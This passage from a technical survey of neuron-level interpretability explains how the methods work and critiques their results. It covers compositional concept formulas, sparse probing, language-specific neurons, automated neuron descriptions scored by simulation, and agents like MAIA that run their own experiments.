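3. Score the new formulas and keep the ten best.
4. Repeat until the formulas reach a maximum length.

Suppose a neuron is active on 600 inputs. The word "sleeping" occurs in 300 inputs, and the neuron is active on 200 of them, so "sleeping" scores 200/700, or 0.29. The word "sitting" occurs in 250 other inputs, and the neuron is active on 200 of those. The formula "sleeping OR sitting" is true of 550 inputs, and the neuron is active on 400 of them, so the formula scores 400/750, or 0.53, and the search keeps it.

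Mu and Andreas first applied this to 512 neurons in an image classifier trained to recognise places. The average score rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Part of this rise is automatic, because a search that allows longer formulas can still return a short one. One neuron scored 0.05 with its best single label, "bullring", and 0.17 with a longer formula that also listed pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields. The formulas also helped them judge polysemantic neurons. They inspected 128 neurons by hand and found that 69% responded to some meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts.

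Their text model performed natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from a first (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. A recurrent network encoded the two sentences, and Mu and Andreas studied the 1,024 neurons in the last hidden layer before the answer. Each of these has one activation per sentence pair, so every concept had to be true or false of a whole pair. The list contained:

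- the presence of each of the 2,000 most common words, separately for premise and hypothesis
- the presence of each part of speech, again separately for each sentence
- whether the two sentences shared more than 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of their words.

Another operator, NEIGHBORS, was true if any of the five words closest in meaning to a given word appeared. Mu and Andreas left out neurons that were active on fewer than 500 of the 10,000 pairs in the query set.

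Many neurons responded to shallow cues. One activated mainly when the hypothesis contained "eating", "sitting" or "sleeping", and its activation pushed the model towards "contradiction". These words are common in contradictory pairs in the training data, because a person asked to contradict a sentence about someone jumping may well write that he is sitting. Another neuron activated when the premise mentioned a man and the hypothesis did not. A third activated when the two sentences shared most of their words, and its activation pushed the model towards "follows".

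A high score does not guarantee a useful formula. One neuron that Mu and Andreas class as unclear scored 0.586, far above the 0.239 of the "sitting" neuron. The unclear neuron's formula requires that the premise contain a noun and that the hypothesis not contain any of three words, which must be true of most pairs. A formula that is true of every input scores the share of inputs on which the neuron is active, so a neuron that is active on most inputs can score well with a formula that rules out almost none of them.

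Mu and Andreas also compared each neuron's score with the model's accuracy on inputs where that neuron was active. Higher scores went with higher accuracy in the image model (a correlation of 0.31) but with lower accuracy in the text model (−0.60). Their explanation for the negative correlation is that the text task needs more than word-matching rules, so a neuron that such a rule describes well is probably following a misleading cue.

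They altered sentences by hand to exploit the cues. The model correctly judged that "The ladies are cooking" follows from a premise about three women preparing a meal in a kitchen. One neuron activated on "nobody" in the hypothesis, so they changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". The right answer is now "neither", since the premise doesn't rule out other cooks, but the model answered "contradiction". Adding "near a couch" to another hypothesis had the same effect, through a neuron that activated on words related to couches. Turning the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole changed the image model's answer to "grotto", and several other classifiers made the same mistake.

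Mu and Andreas give only a handful of these examples and no success rate. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, criticises them for not validating whether the explanations are grounded. The altered sentences are some evidence that the formulas are right, but the word "nobody" affects many neurons at once. Ablating the "nobody" neuron and checking whether the mistake disappeared would have been a more direct test.

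### Sparse probing

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a network's activations. If a probe can tell French from other languages using a whole layer, the layer contains that information, but it could be in one neuron or spread over thousands. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, therefore limited the probe to a set $S$ of at most $k$ neurons:

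$$P(\text{feature present}) = \mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(b + \sum_{j \in S} w_j a_j\Big), \qquad |S| \le k$$

With $k = 1$, the probe uses the single neuron that best predicts the label. Finding the best set is harder for larger $k$, because a layer of 8,192 neurons contains about 90 billion sets of three. Gurnee and colleagues first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples. For small $k$, they then used an algorithm that provably finds the best set among the remaining neurons. For larger $k$, they trained a series of probes, each time dropping the neurons with the smallest weights.

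They ran these probes on seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 features. The features included the language of a text, programming languages, parts of speech, compound words, and facts about people such as their occupation. The main measure was the F1 score on held-out text.

Some features seemed to have a dedicated neuron, mostly in the middle layers. These features were properties of a whole passage, such as being in French, being written in the programming language Go, or coming from a US patent. The Go neuron activated on the word "return" in Go code but not in other languages that use the same keyword. Gurnee and colleagues found the French neuron by averaging activations over each passage. This method could equally have found a neuron for French nouns, but they ruled that out by checking the neuron's activation on every token.

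Ablating a context neuron made the model worse at predicting the kind of text the neuron responds to, and barely changed its predictions on other text. In the smallest model, ablating one neuron raised the prediction loss on French by 8%, but in the largest the increase was 0.2%. The largest model has about 524,000 neurons and the smallest about 12,000, so the largest may have more neurons that carry information about French. A good probe score for a single neuron in a large model therefore does not show that the model depends on that neuron.

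Larger models did not always represent a feature with fewer neurons. For some facts about people, a probe on a single neuron worked well only in larger models, while results for parts of speech hardly changed with size. Gurnee and colleagues also suggest that features can split as models grow. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting.

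### Superposition in early layers

The same study provides some of the most direct evidence for superposition in a real language model. For each of 21 compound words, such as "social security", Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that activate on the compound but not when either word appears next to a different word. In the early layers, they found many single neurons that separated the two cases almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also activated on many unrelated phrases. For one neuron that responds to "prime factors", 16 of the top 20 exemplars from 10 billion tokens were German words beginning with "Schönhe", so someone reading only the exemplars would have missed the compound word.

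Several such neurons can still identify a phrase together. Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 2 on "social security" and 4 on one other phrase, which is different for each neuron. None of them responds most strongly to "social security", but their activations add up to 6 on it and only 4 on each of the other phrases. Gurnee and colleagues found three real neurons like this, whose summed activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they observed. Superposition suits phrases because only one two-word phrase can end at a given token, so two of them never interfere there.

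The weights give less direct evidence. In a simplified model of superposition, a neuron needs large input weights and a strongly negative bias (a constant added to its input) to ignore partial matches. Gurnee and colleagues found this combination mainly in the first quarter of the layers.

If a probe fails with one neuron but succeeds with several, the feature is not necessarily in superposition. A set of neurons for separate sports could together identify athletes, even if each neuron has a single clear meaning. Checking which neurons activate together can help. If only one sport neuron activates for each athlete, the feature is a union of narrower ones. But a feature such as "living female soccer player" may need three neurons at once, one each for being alive, being female and playing soccer. This check can't distinguish such a combination from superposition.

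### How the labels limit the result

The choice of negative examples partly determines which neuron a search finds. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of searching for a politician neuron. If the dataset contains only the names of politicians and other people, the probe may pick a neuron for politics in general. If it contains politicians' names and random words, the probe may pick a neuron for people.

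The proportion of negative examples in the test set also affects the result. Suppose a neuron activates on 95% of titles and 1% of other text. If half the test set is titles, 99% of the neuron's activations are on titles. If titles make up one token in a thousand, as they might in ordinary text, about 9% are. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations in a larger sample. Most of the other activations were on section headings.

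Labels may also fail to match the categories the network uses. Mu and Andreas found an image neuron whose best formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". It responded to vertical rails, which all three share, but the dataset had no label for rails. In a language model, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that activated on every passive verb and also on some neighbouring prepositions. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey, raises the possibility that models learn concepts about language that linguists have not defined. Searching existing labels would not name such a concept, although low precision or recall can show that the nearest label fits badly.

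### Language-specific neurons

Language is an unusually convenient label, because large amounts of text already come sorted by it. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, used it to score every neuron in several models, including LLaMA-2 and BLOOM, on how unevenly it activates across languages. Most of their experiments covered seven: English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese. The method, language activation probability entropy (LAPE), works as follows:

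1. For each language $k$, measure the activation probability $p_k$, the share of tokens on which the neuron's activation is above zero. Tang and colleagues used 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language.
2. Divide by the total, so that the values sum to one: $p'_k = p_k / \sum_m p_m$.
3. Compute the entropy, $\mathrm{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \log p'_k$.
4. Keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, provided that they are active often enough in at least one language.

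Entropy is low when one language accounts for most of the total and highest when all languages contribute equally. For two hypothetical neurons, using natural logarithms:

| Neuron | Activation probability in French | In each of the six other languages | French share after step 2 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| General | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 1.95 |

The minimum in step 4 is necessary because step 2 discards the overall level of activity. A neuron with probabilities of 0.006 and 0.0001 would also have an entropy of 0.47, though it is almost never active. Tang and colleagues set the minimum at the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities, which was 0.515 for the largest LLaMA-2 model. In gated models they looked only at the gate, so a neuron they counted as active could be either adding its output weights to the residual stream or subtracting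 them.

In LLaMA-2 70B, they selected about 23,000 of 2.29 million neurons. English had only 836, while each of the other languages had around 5,000 or 6,000. They then set the neurons for one language to zero, which raised perplexity mainly for that language. Perplexity is higher the worse a model predicts a text. They also asked the 70B model open-ended questions and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 10. Zeroing the Chinese neurons lowered the model's score in Chinese from 4.30 to 2.46, while zeroing random neurons lowered it to 4.18.

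The effect was less selective for related languages. Zeroing the French neurons lowered the French score from 4.19 to 2.50, but zeroing the Spanish ones lowered it almost as far, to 2.57. Tang and colleagues also tried raising activations. LLaMA-2 often answered Indonesian questions in another language, but raising the Indonesian neurons to their average activation for Indonesian text increased the share of answers in Indonesian from 40% to 99%.

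### Later tests of language-specific neurons

Later studies agree most on steering: changing these neurons can change the language a model writes in. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B six simple questions in each of 21 languages and tried to make it answer in another. They set the neurons for the question's language to zero and added the target language's average activations to the neurons for that language. The model answered in the target language in up to 55.4% of cases, compared with about 43% when they replaced the activations instead. An automatic detector identified the language of the answers, so these figures don't measure the quality of the answers.

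*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates above 90% across different languages and models, but with a much easier test. An attempt counted as a success if the target-language answer became at all more likely relative to the original answer, even if the model would still have given the original.

Studies agree less on where the neurons are. Tang and colleagues found them mostly in the first and last layers of LLaMA-2, with few in between. Gurgurov and colleagues studied newer models and found the neurons mostly in the later layers. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) also places them mainly in the final layers of models trained to follow instructions.

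It is doubtful that steering makes models better at tasks. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo on English tasks, tested them in languages such as Hindi and Vietnamese, and changed the test language's neurons in several ways. None of these changes consistently improved performance, and fine-tuning those neurons did no better than fine-tuning random ones. Gurgurov and colleagues report modest gains on similar tasks, and credit them partly to adding activations instead of replacing them. Rahmanisa and colleagues found that strengthening a language's own neurons changed average accuracy by between −0.76 and +1.27 points, depending on the model and task. Strengthening another language's neurons usually lowered average accuracy, by up to 7 points.

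Mondal and colleagues also conclude that setting the neurons to zero does little harm to task performance. Their results support this for natural language inference, where Llama's scores fell by at most 1.5 points, but not for question answering with neurons chosen by LAPE. There, Llama's share of exactly correct answers fell from 56% to 33% in Chinese and from 38% to 23% in Hindi.

Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, give the strongest evidence against LAPE. They tested LLaMA-2 7B on multiple-choice questions in three languages, each time zeroing the neurons assigned to the language of the test. Their own method, CRANE, works backwards from the model's output to estimate how much each neuron contributed to it. Accuracy, in percent, was:

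| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Chosen by LAPE | 45.8 | 34.1 | 38.3 |
| Chosen at random | 42.5 | 31.7 | 36.0 |
| Chosen by CRANE | 34.8 | 33.1 | 22.3 |

Zeroing LAPE's neurons did less damage than zeroing the same number of random ones. Zeroing CRANE's neurons did more damage in English and Vietnamese, but zeroing its Chinese set did less damage to Chinese than zeroing random neurons, and zeroing its English set lowered the Vietnamese score by 9 points. The tests are also fairly insensitive, because the Chinese and Vietnamese scores could not fall far before reaching 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options.

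These results don't necessarily contradict Tang and colleagues, who measured how well the model predicts and writes text. A model can answer a multiple-choice question without writing any Vietnamese, so the neurons may matter more for producing a language than for understanding it. Le and Li's results on open-ended questions don't fit this explanation, because zeroing LAPE's Vietnamese neurons slightly improved the answers in Vietnamese. But the unaltered model scored only 1.9 out of 10 on those questions, which makes small changes hard to interpret.

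Part of the problem may be how LAPE chooses neurons. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) points out that LAPE records only whether an activation is above zero, so it scores a neuron as general if its activation is always positive, even when it is much higher for English than for other languages. The paper proposes comparing the whole distribution of activations in each language, including negative values, and selecting neurons whose distribution for one language or a small group of languages differs from the rest.

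Tests on Llama-3.1-8B ablated neurons by replacing each activation with its average over the other languages. Ablating LAPE's English neurons did no measurable damage to English. Ablating the new method's English neurons raised the prediction loss on English Wikipedia by 1.47, which more than quadruples perplexity if the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual. Ablating the new method's Chinese neurons raised the loss by only 0.01. Most of the neurons it linked to Chinese also responded distinctively to Japanese, and ablating that shared set raised the loss by 1.24 for Chinese and 0.92 for Japanese.

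Because of such shared neurons, the result depends on which languages the researcher compares. For example, a neuron with an activation probability of 0.60 in both Chinese and Japanese and 0.01 in five other languages would have a LAPE entropy of about 0.9. If the researcher left out Japanese, the entropy would fall to about 0.4, and the neuron would look specific to Chinese.

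## Writing descriptions automatically

Someone still has to read a neuron's exemplars, and labelled text can only return labels that someone has thought of in advance. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 read the exemplars and write a description for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019. They also automated the scoring, based on the idea that a reader who has only a good description should be able to predict where the neuron activates in new text.

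### Explain, simulate and score

The procedure involves three models: the subject model, whose neurons need descriptions, the explainer, which writes them, and the simulator, which predicts activations from them. Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 for the last two. For each neuron, the steps are:

1. Run excerpts of 64 tokens through the subject model and record the neuron's activation at every token.
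2. Take the excerpts with the highest single activations, and rescale the activations to run from 0 to 10.
3. Give these excerpts to the explainer as a list, with one token per line followed by its activation. The explainer writes a short description.
4. Give the simulator the description and some new excerpts, without the activations. It predicts a value from 0 to 10 for each token.
5. Compute the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This is the simulation score.

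Sources differ on the numbers in steps 1 and 2. Atkinson and Feucht report 50,000 excerpts, of which GPT-4 received the top 20. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports 60,000, of which GPT-4 received the top five.

In step 4, the simulated activation is the average of the simulator's possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. If the simulator gives "10" a probability of 0.8 and "5" a probability of 0.2, the simulated activation is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. This calculation needs the simulator's token probabilities, which most commercial models don't provide.

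The score is the ordinary Pearson correlation. With $a_i$ for the real activation at token $i$, $s_i$ for the simulated one, and bars for averages,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}}$$

Suppose the description is "words for moving on foot" and the new text has six tokens:

| Token | Real activation | Simulated activation | Product of deviations |
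|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| ran | 8 | 9 | 30 |
| home | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| and | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| danced | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| alone | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Both columns of activations average 3. The products of the paired deviations from this average add up to 72, and the squared deviations add up to 56 for the real activations and 108 for the simulated ones, so the score is 72/√(56 × 108), or about 0.93. The simulator did not predict the weak response to "alone", but this lowered the score only slightly. With the description "words about houses", the simulator might predict 9 for "home" and 0 for everything else, which would score −0.29.

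The score is a correlation, so dividing every simulated value by three would not change it. A high score therefore means that the description predicts where the neuron is more or less active, but it gives little information about how strong the activations are.

The choice of text matters as much for scoring as for finding exemplars. Since most neurons activate rarely, a score from random text alone depends on a few tokens. Atkinson and Feucht report that Bills and colleagues also computed "top-and-random" scores, on a mixture of strongly activating and random excerpts. The random excerpts penalise broad descriptions. For example, "English text" might score fairly well on the top excerpts, but the simulator would also predict high activations on random English sentences, where the neuron is inactive.

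Bills and colleagues checked the correlation against a more direct measure, ablation scoring. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while the model ran, and measured how far its predictions for the next token moved. The score compares this shift with the one from fixing the neuron at its average activation:

$$1 - \frac{\text{shift with simulated activations}}{\text{shift with the average activation}}$$

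A perfect simulation scores 1, and one that does no better than predicting a constant scores 0. Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, so they relied mainly on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. They also confirmed that people tended to prefer higher-scoring descriptions. This check guards against descriptions that help the simulator in ways that mean nothing to a human reader.

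### Results for GPT-2 XL

Most of the descriptions were poor. Their average score was 0.151, according to a later study by Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. OpenAI announced that over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, scored at least 0.8. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) counted about 1,700 such neurons in the released data, or 0.6%, and their audit of those neurons had discouraging results. The second count is the better one to use because it comes from publicly available data.

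Scores were lower in later layers. Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 best-scoring neurons were mostly in the early layers. Voita and colleagues found that many early-layer neurons in OPT respond to particular tokens. Scores also fell sharply as Bills and colleagues moved to larger subject models. OpenAI suggests that the two trends may be related, because larger models have more late layers. Scores rose slowly as the explainer model improved, but GPT-4 still wrote worse descriptions than people did.

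OpenAI describes most of the well-explained neurons as "not very interesting". The more interesting neurons often responded differently depending on context, and the researchers found many of these by hand. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024) lists several. One activates on "had" only when the text is about how things could have been different, and another activates on "together" only after "get". A third activates when a sequence breaks its pattern, as in 1, 2, 3, 5. A fourth activates where the next word is likely to be "from", whatever the current word is.

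A low score can have at least three causes: the explainer missed the pattern, the simulator failed to apply a correct description, or the neuron has no pattern that can be described in a sentence. Bills and colleagues had some evidence on each.

"Language models can explain neurons in language models" introduces 19 "neuron puzzles" for testing the explainer. These are artificial sets of activations with a known correct description, so the explainer's answer can be judged without a simulator. In another experiment, GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples to its own description, then revised the description based on the neuron's measured activation on them. This raised scores, so some of the first descriptions had missed something. Larger models were better simulators but remained below human performance.

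To address the third cause, they explained directions in a layer's activations instead of individual neurons. They started with a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it, and then adjusted the direction to fit the simulated activations better, repeating both steps. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Part of that gap arises because the method adjusts each direction to raise its score, while neurons are fixed. But the result shows that the explainer and simulator can score well on some directions in this layer, so the neurons' low scores are partly due to the neurons themselves.

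### How to present the activations

The list of tokens and numbers in step 3 is hard to read. It uses about four times as many tokens as the text alone and breaks every sentence into fragments. Lee and colleagues tested four alternatives on the same GPT-2 XL neurons. "Summary" gives the plain text followed by a list of the most strongly activating tokens. "Highlight" puts square brackets around those tokens in the text. The other two combine brackets with a list, and one of them includes activation values in the list.

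| Format | Tokens per prompt | Score, GPT-3.5 as explainer | Score, GPT-4 as explainer | Human rating, GPT-3.5 | Human rating, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 2,338 | 0.096 | 0.121 | 3.49 | 4.37 |
| Summary | 959 | 0.125 | 0.124 | 4.31 | 4.40 |
| Highlight | 886 | 0.113 | 0.124 | 4.05 | 4.27 |
| Brackets and list | 1,032 | 0.124 | 0.119 | 4.20 | 4.35 |
| Brackets and list with values | 1,360 | 0.109 | 0.122 | 3.84 | 4.31 |

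The scores are for randomly chosen neurons. The human ratings, from 1 to 5, are for neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data. Five of the paper's authors gave these ratings without knowing which format had produced each description. Simpler formats helped GPT-3.5 considerably but made no significant difference to GPT-4, so their main benefit for a strong explainer is lower cost.

The ratings are strikingly high compared with the simulation scores, which averaged below 0.3 for every format and explainer on neurons from the same better-explained group. Some of the difference is probably due to the simulator, which was a version of GPT-3.5. The rest may be due to differences between the two tasks. A rater sees the neuron's activations and judges whether the description fits them, while a simulator has to predict the activation on each token without seeing any. A description such as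 "legal language" can fit the activations but provide little information for predicting their values on individual tokens.

Later pipelines mostly highlight tokens. Choi and colleagues found that the original list gave worse descriptions with GPT-4o-mini too. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing neurons and features, still offers a version of OpenAI's list-based prompt. Since May 2025, this version has also shown the explainer which output tokens the unit makes more likely.

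### Every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct

Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, scaled the procedure up to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that people were using. It has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, 458,752 in all. Because the neurons are gated, they kept separate exemplars for each end of the activation range and wrote two descriptions per neuron. The two descriptions are sometimes related. For example, one neuron's highest activations were on text about the east coast of the United States and other eastern places, and its lowest were on text about the Pacific Northwest.

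The excerpts came from the million chat transcripts in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 10 billion tokens from FineWeb. Each excerpt had up to 95 tokens, 30 of which were the standard opening of a Llama chat. The data were divided into three equal parts, one for finding exemplars, one for choosing among descriptions and one for final tests.

The biggest improvement came from writing many descriptions and keeping the best. For each end of a neuron's range, the explainer received between 10 and 20 exemplars with the activating tokens highlighted, and one solved puzzle as an example of the task. Varying the exemplars and the puzzle produced different descriptions. For one neuron in the last layer, five attempts had these scores:

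| Description, abridged | Score |
|---|---|
| Specific delimited terms, particularly technical ones | 0.04 |
| Tokens with certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" | 0.86 |
| Terms related to technical information or official documents | 0.01 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |

The exemplars included an English legal notice, a Russian message about datasets, an Italian sentence about black holes and a software bug report. A single attempt could easily have produced "technical terms". The fourth description is a plausible summary of those texts, but the simulator couldn't use it to predict the neuron's activations.

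The average score of the best description rose with the number of attempts $k$ along a power law, quickly at first and then slowly. Adding more solved examples to the prompt made the results worse, as did asking the explainer to reason step by step. Choi and colleagues suspect that both changes made the descriptions more alike, leaving fewer distinct ones to choose from.

Choosing among 25 descriptions for every neuron requires a simulator that takes little compute to run. The simulator is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned to output an activation level from 0 to 10 at each token, given a description and a text. Correct descriptions to train on did not exist yet, so a first simulator was trained on randomly chosen descriptions. It was used to pick the best description for each of 2,000 other neurons, and a second simulator was trained on those descriptions.

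They also had the explainer, GPT-4o-mini, write 50 descriptions for each end of 2,000 neurons, then fine-tuned it on the best description from each set. The original model would have needed about 150 attempts to match what the fine-tuned one achieved in 50. They then used the fine-tuned model to describe every neuron, with 25 attempts each time. Finally, they trained an explainer with 8 billion parameters on descriptions from the finished database. It scored slightly better than GPT-4o-mini, but the released descriptions are GPT-4o-mini's.

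To compare automatic descriptions with human ones, one of the researchers described one end of each of 100 randomly chosen neurons, using the same exemplars. The researcher could test descriptions on the simulator and revise them, and tried about three per neuron in 3.6 minutes. On the final test data, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55, and the automatic description scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons. The fine-tuned simulator had learned from descriptions much like the ones it was scoring, so the researchers repeated the test with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which had no such training. The averages fell to 0.38 for the automatic descriptions and 0.34 for the human ones, and the automatic description scored higher for 65 neurons.

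The automatic method had 25 attempts and the human had three, so this compares the methods more than skill at reading exemplars. It is still the practical comparison, since nobody will pay an expert to write 25 descriptions per neuron. At 3.6 minutes each, even one description per neuron would take an expert about 27,500 hours. The automatic database cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million units of GPT-2 would have cost around $200,000, or 13 cents each, with earlier methods, and that its own pipeline could do it for between $1,300 and $8,500.

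Transluce's average score of 0.61 can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 0.151 as a measure of description quality, because the two studies used different subject models, corpora and simulators. Changing only the simulator lowered Transluce's average to 0.38. Transluce's scoring set also had 20 top excerpts for every five random ones. The pattern across layers differed between the studies too, with Transluce's average falling from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rising. In layers 14 to 18 and in the last two, the scores formed two separate groups, so few neurons there scored near the average. Selecting the best description and reporting its score on the same dataset inflates the results slightly, by about 0.04 in Transluce's check.

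Choi and colleagues worry that a fine-tuned simulator can learn associations between wording and activations that make no sense to people, and that best-of-$k$ selection would then favour descriptions that exploit them. They also worry that the descriptions cover only the strongest activations. When they looked for the neurons most responsible for a particular answer, those neurons' activations were often below that range. They also found neurons with descriptions about the Bible that activated on examples unrelated to it.

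### Several descriptions for one neuron

A polysemantic neuron may have no good single description, however many attempts the explainer makes. Kopf and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, therefore sort a neuron's exemplars into groups before describing them:

1. Cut the C4 corpus into excerpts of 512 tokens and average the neuron's activation over each one.
2. Take 1,000 excerpts spread evenly over the top 1% of these averages.
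3. Turn each excerpt into a vector with a sentence-embedding model, which places similar texts close together, and sort the vectors into five clusters.
4. Give the 20 most activating excerpts in each cluster, with the active tokens in brackets, to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which writes one description per cluster.

Spreading the sample over the top 1% makes it less likely that the sample contains only one kind of text. For a neuron that responds to both cities and dates, for example, texts about cities might otherwise fill the sample. However, averaging over 512 tokens can miss a rare word that produces one sharp peak.

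PRISM always produces five descriptions, even for a neuron with a single clear pattern. The less similar the descriptions are on average, the more polysemantic the neuron appears to be. Five paraphrases suggest that it represents one concept. OpenAI's data lists neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic, but PRISM's descriptions for it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

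Kopf and colleagues tested a description by generating texts that fit it and comparing the neuron's activations on those texts with its activations on control texts. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen matching text activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen control. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level.

| Descriptions tested | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
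| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| One description from an earlier method | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Five borrowed from other neurons, best | 0.65 | not tested |
| Five borrowed from other neurons, average | 0.52 | not tested |

The earlier method is that of Bills and colleagues for GPT-2 XL, and for Llama it is one that also uses the neuron's effect on the output. Kopf and colleagues emphasise the first row, but taking the best of five descriptions raises the score automatically. The best of five descriptions written for other neurons scores 0.65, as high as the single description written for the right neuron. PRISM's 0.85 is well above that, so at least one of its five descriptions usually captures something real. On average, though, a PRISM description for Llama scores hardly better than chance, so a reader given all five can't assume that the neuron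 responds to all five things. The comparison with human judgement was too small to settle this, since one of the paper's authors labelled the clusters for only six units.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) groups the descriptions instead of the exemplars. GPT-4o writes several long descriptions of a neuron's exemplars, mentioning every plausible cue. A second step splits these into single conditions, each beginning "This neuron activates when". The method then clusters the conditions by meaning and keeps the most central one in each cluster. GPT-4o rewrites each remaining condition in up to five rounds. In each round, it receives the earlier versions with their simulation scores, writes eight new ones and keeps the best.

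They tested the 200 neurons that activate most often in each of four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Compared with the same pipeline without rewriting, the rewriting raised average scores by about 0.05 in Llama (from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5, for example) and by 0.06 to 0.10 in the other two models. The pipeline selects the version with the highest simulation score from up to 40 rewrites of each description, so some gain would appear even if the feedback didn't help GPT-4o. Forty independent attempts without feedback, similar to Transluce's method, would have been a more informative baseline.

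The number of descriptions per neuron, around five in Llama and a little over two in the other models, is also an uncertain measure of polysemanticity. For a Llama neuron that Transluce's method linked to American towns with universities, such as Corvallis and Auburn, NeuronScope gives three descriptions: the word "Rolla", towns known for a notable institution or event, and populated places anywhere in the world. Rolla is one of those towns, so each description includes the one before it. The three look more like guesses at how general one concept is than like separate concepts.

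Automatic descriptions may also pick up the formatting of the prompt, as the paper's worked example suggests. GPT-4o first described neuron 8893 in layer 5 in terms of words such as "calculate" and "compute", but none of the six final descriptions mentions this. One of the six refers to code with nothing, or something odd, inside double curly braces. The method also appears to use double curly braces to highlight activating tokens for GPT-4o. If so, that description is partly about the prompt's formatting, and five rounds of refinement did not remove the mistake.

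### Agents that run their own experiments

All of these methods describe existing text. A researcher who suspected that a neuron responds to bow ties would want to test this by adding one to a picture. MAIA, which MIT researchers introduced in 2024 for image models, runs such tests automatically. In MAIA, GPT-4V writes short Python programs to call tools that fetch a neuron's exemplars, generate images from a prompt, edit an image according to an instruction and return the neuron's activation on any picture. GPT-4V proposes hypotheses, tests them and uses the results to plan the next test until it reaches a description. In an example from MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, adding a bow tie to a picture of a face increased a neuron's activation. Since the face stayed the same, the tie caused the increase, assuming the editing tool changed nothing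 else of importance.

The evaluation compared descriptions from MAIA, MILAN and human experts on 100 neurons from each of three image networks. The experts used the same tools as MAIA and described a quarter of the neurons. For each description, GPT-4 wrote prompts for seven images that should activate the neuron and seven that should not, which made 42 prompts for a neuron with all three descriptions. A fresh copy of GPT-4 then picked the seven prompts that fit each description best and the seven that fit it worst, and the neuron's activations on the resulting images showed whether the description had predicted them. MAIA's descriptions did better than MILAN's on all three networks and often did as well as the experts'. This method only compares descriptions with one another, so if all three miss part of what a neuron responds to, the prompts will not test for it.

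MAIA's designers also report that it needs human supervision because it tends to seek confirmation of its first idea and draw conclusions from too few images. Its performance also depends heavily on the model inside it. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reran MAIA with GPT-4o and got no description on the first attempt for about 10 neurons in one network and 20 in another. Three open models failed as replacements, partly because they could not write code that ran. Open models have since improved enough for *AnyBottle* (2026) to include a shortened MAIA prompt for models that run locally, with up to 25 rounds of experiments per concept. This work is also on images, as is *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), which extends MAIA's tools to find which visual attributes a model relies on.

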